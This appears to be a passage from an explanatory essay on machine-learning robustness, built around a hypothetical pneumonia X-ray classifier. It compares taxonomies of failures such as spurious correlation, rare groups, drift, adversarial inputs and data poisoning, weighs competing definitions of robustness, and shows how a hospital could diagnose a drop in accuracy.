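A classifier can do badly on a rare group both because it had few training examples from that group and because it learned a shortcut that works for everyone else. Suppose few of the training X-rays come from patients over 85, and the classifier has also learned to rely on breathing tubes. The invented figures show the share of pneumonia cases it misses.

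| Age | With a breathing tube | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 85 or under | 5% | 20% |
| Over 85 | 15% | 50% |

Among younger patients, the absence of a tube adds 15 points to the classifier's miss rate. Among patients with a tube, being over 85 adds 10 points. If the two effects added up, the classifier would miss 30% of cases among older patients without a tube. It misses 50%, so the other 20 points come from the combination. One possible reason is that the classifier has learned little about older lungs and so depends more on the tube. We can't assign those 20 points to rarity or to the spurious correlation alone.

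Giving more weight to a rare group during training can make a spurious correlation worse. If nearly all the older pneumonia patients in the training set had a tube, giving more weight to all older patients would strengthen the link between tubes and pneumonia. Engineers would instead need to give more weight to older pneumonia patients without a tube, if the training set contains enough of them.

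In a benchmark such as Waterbirds, spurious correlation and underrepresentation of the minority group are hard to separate because a stronger correlation makes that group smaller. Among 1,000 waterbirds, raising the share pictured on water from 95% to 99% reduces the number pictured on land from 50 to 10.

### Three other classifications

Classifications made for other purposes divide the field differently. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 intentional failures and 6 unintended ones, to give engineers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. It also records whether the attacker in each intentional failure violates the usual technical notion of authorised access. In seven of them, including altered inputs and poisoned data, there is no violation because the attacker can submit data like any other user. The four that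 involve a violation include backdoors planted by a malicious provider and tampering with models that others download. Lawyers need this distinction because a law against unauthorised access may not cover someone who only submits harmful data.

The list has no entries for spurious correlations, drift over time or rare groups, but it includes failures outside the six categories, such as stealing a model or recovering private training data. Its entries also overlap. A model that fails in fog because nobody tested it there belongs under both "common corruption", a change in the data, and "incomplete testing", an omission by the developers.

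The NIST report, which is for people who have to secure AI systems, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For models that make predictions, the main goals are to disrupt the service, cause wrong predictions or extract private information. The capabilities include controlling training data, test data, source code or the model itself, and submitting queries. A hospital can use this list of capabilities to identify which attacks staff and outsiders could carry out. For example, someone who can only submit X-rays and see the results could search for an adversarial example, but could not plant a backdoor unless the hospital later trained on those X-rays.

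Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that happen without an attacker. They also use "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy. A classifier could be robust in this sense and still fail at a hospital with different scanners.

Freiesleben and Grote sort failures by the source of the change into four types: no change in distribution, natural shifts, adversarial shifts and shifts that the model causes. To help developers identify the type, they ask whether the deployment data resemble the training data, whether the data change naturally over time, whether the environment adapts strategically in a way that harms performance, and whether the model affects the environment. Their classification helps in planning what to test, but it leaves out poisoning and has no separate type for rare groups.

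These types also overlap. Freiesleben and Grote call an environment adversarial if it adapts strategically to the model's disadvantage. Loan applicants who game a lender's rule fit that definition, yet Freiesleben and Grote discuss them under shifts that the model causes. Their example of label shift is questionable too, because they describe new COVID-19 variants that made a dry cough and loss of smell less common among patients. The variants changed the symptoms typical of a label, whereas label shift is a change in how common the label is.

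### Whether "robustness" names one thing

These failures overlap, but they may not have enough in common to share a name. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 380 papers, found that "robustness" is ill-defined and that subfields use the term differently. The general definition it reports concerns errors in a model's own parameters, while most of the research it describes concerns attacks or natural changes to inputs.

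Freiesleben and Grote argue that "robustness" is more than an umbrella term for unrelated phenomena, because every robustness claim has the same structure: a target stays within a tolerance when something else changes within a domain. The best argument for this view is that it makes vague claims testable and comparable. An engineer concerned with attacks on cars and an epidemiologist concerned with how people react to forecasts can both state what must stay stable, within what tolerance and under which changes. On this view, their fields differ in purpose but use the same concept of robustness.

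A shared definition can also show that an apparent conflict is partly about words. In *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) argue that this is true of studies that disagree on whether robustness conflicts with accuracy. Their basic measure is the probability that a model's prediction stays the same when an input changes at random in a specified way. It ignores whether the prediction is right, so a classifier that answers "healthy" for every X-ray gets the maximum robustness score.

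Tibo and colleagues then connect robustness to accuracy with a simple bound. Suppose a model has accuracy *a*, the changes alter the correct label of at most a share *e* of inputs, and they alter the model's prediction for a share *d*. Its accuracy on the changed inputs is then at least

$$a-e-d$$

If the X-ray classifier is 92% accurate, and added grain changes the correct label for 1% of images and the prediction for 5%, the classifier's accuracy on the grainy images is at least 86%.

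Freiesleben and Grote, by contrast, require good performance on familiar data before a model can count as robust, which rules out the classifier that always answers "healthy". The same model is therefore robust under one general theory of robustness but not under another. A shared structure may still be possible, but researchers have not agreed on one.

The strongest objection to a single definition is that one broad enough to cover every failure doesn't help an engineer fix any of them. Training on noise makes networks more accurate on noisy images and less accurate on foggy ones, although both cases fit the definition equally well. Tibo and colleagues themselves developed separate training methods for small perturbations and for larger distribution shifts. The definition also doesn't establish that stability is desirable. Freiesleben and Grote mention heatmaps that are meant to explain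 a network's decisions but stay much the same when the network changes, and this robustness makes them worse explanations.

The objection is right about remedies, but it does not refute the shared structure. Freiesleben and Grote separate testing robustness from improving it, and they judge each remedy against a particular deployment distribution. A hospital can use their definition to decide what to test and when the result is unacceptable, but it also has to find the cause of a failure to choose a repair.

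### Diagnosing a drop in accuracy

Suppose the X-ray classifier's accuracy falls from 92% last year to 84% this year. The new figure comes from 1,000 X-rays, so its margin of error is about 2.3 points and chance is unlikely to explain the drop. A second radiologist has confirmed the labels. The table gives one possible explanation from each of the six categories and a result that would support it.

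| Explanation | Category | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| A new portable machine produces grainier images. | Distortion | Adding the same grain to last year's X-rays lowers accuracy to 84%. |
| A new virus causes pneumonias that look different. | Drift | Accuracy is low for patients with the virus and still 92% for the rest. |
| A nearby geriatric hospital has closed, and more patients are over 85. | Rare group | Accuracy within each age group has not changed. |
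| A fraudster alters image files before the classifier receives them. | Attack on inputs | Accuracy returns to 92% on the scanner's stored originals. |
| A clinic's scanner prints a grey square by default. Its patients were nearly all healthy in the training data, but many now have pneumonia. | Spurious correlation | Covering the square restores accuracy to 92%. |
| A technician switched on the same square before the training data were collected, so that the classifier would learn to clear such X-rays. | Poisoning | Covering the square restores accuracy to 92%. |

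If only one explanation is true, these tests can distinguish between the explanations in 14 of the 15 possible pairs. To decide between the virus and the fraudster, for example, the hospital can run the classifier on the stored originals. Accuracy will recover if the fraudster is responsible, but not if the virus is.

The age explanation is easy to miss because the classifier has not become less accurate for patients of any age. Suppose it is 93% accurate for patients aged 85 or under and 63% accurate for older ones. If the older group grows from 1 in 30 patients to 9 in 30, overall accuracy falls from 92% to 84%. In the earlier loss decomposition, this part of the loss comes from a change in the inputs, not in how they relate to the labels.

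Where the errors occur may not be enough to identify their cause. If the new portable machine serves mainly the geriatric ward, most of the grainy images will show patients over 85, and errors will be concentrated both in grainy images and in patients over 85. Adding the grain to last year's X-rays of younger patients isolates its effect. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this approach, in which engineers reproduce a suspected change on reference data and measure its effect on the model. It recommends separating changes in the population from changes in how the data are produced, and also measuring their joint effect.

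For example, suppose the older group grows by less than in the case above and the new machine also comes into use. Reweighting last year's X-rays to match this year's ages lowers accuracy from 92% to 89%, adding only the new machine's grain lowers it to 90%, and doing both lowers it to 84%. The two changes lower accuracy by three and two points on their own, so the other three points of the eight-point drop occur only when both are present.

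No test on the images or the classifier can distinguish the last two explanations in the table, because the same scanner prints the same square in both cases, so the training data, the model and its errors are identical. If the technician had also changed labels from "pneumonia" to "healthy", a radiologist could find the false labels, although a clerical fault might produce them too. Otherwise the hospital needs evidence from outside the data, such as a log of who changed the scanner's settings. The classifier needs the same repair either way, but if the technician acted on purpose, the hospital also has to check everything else they could have altered.
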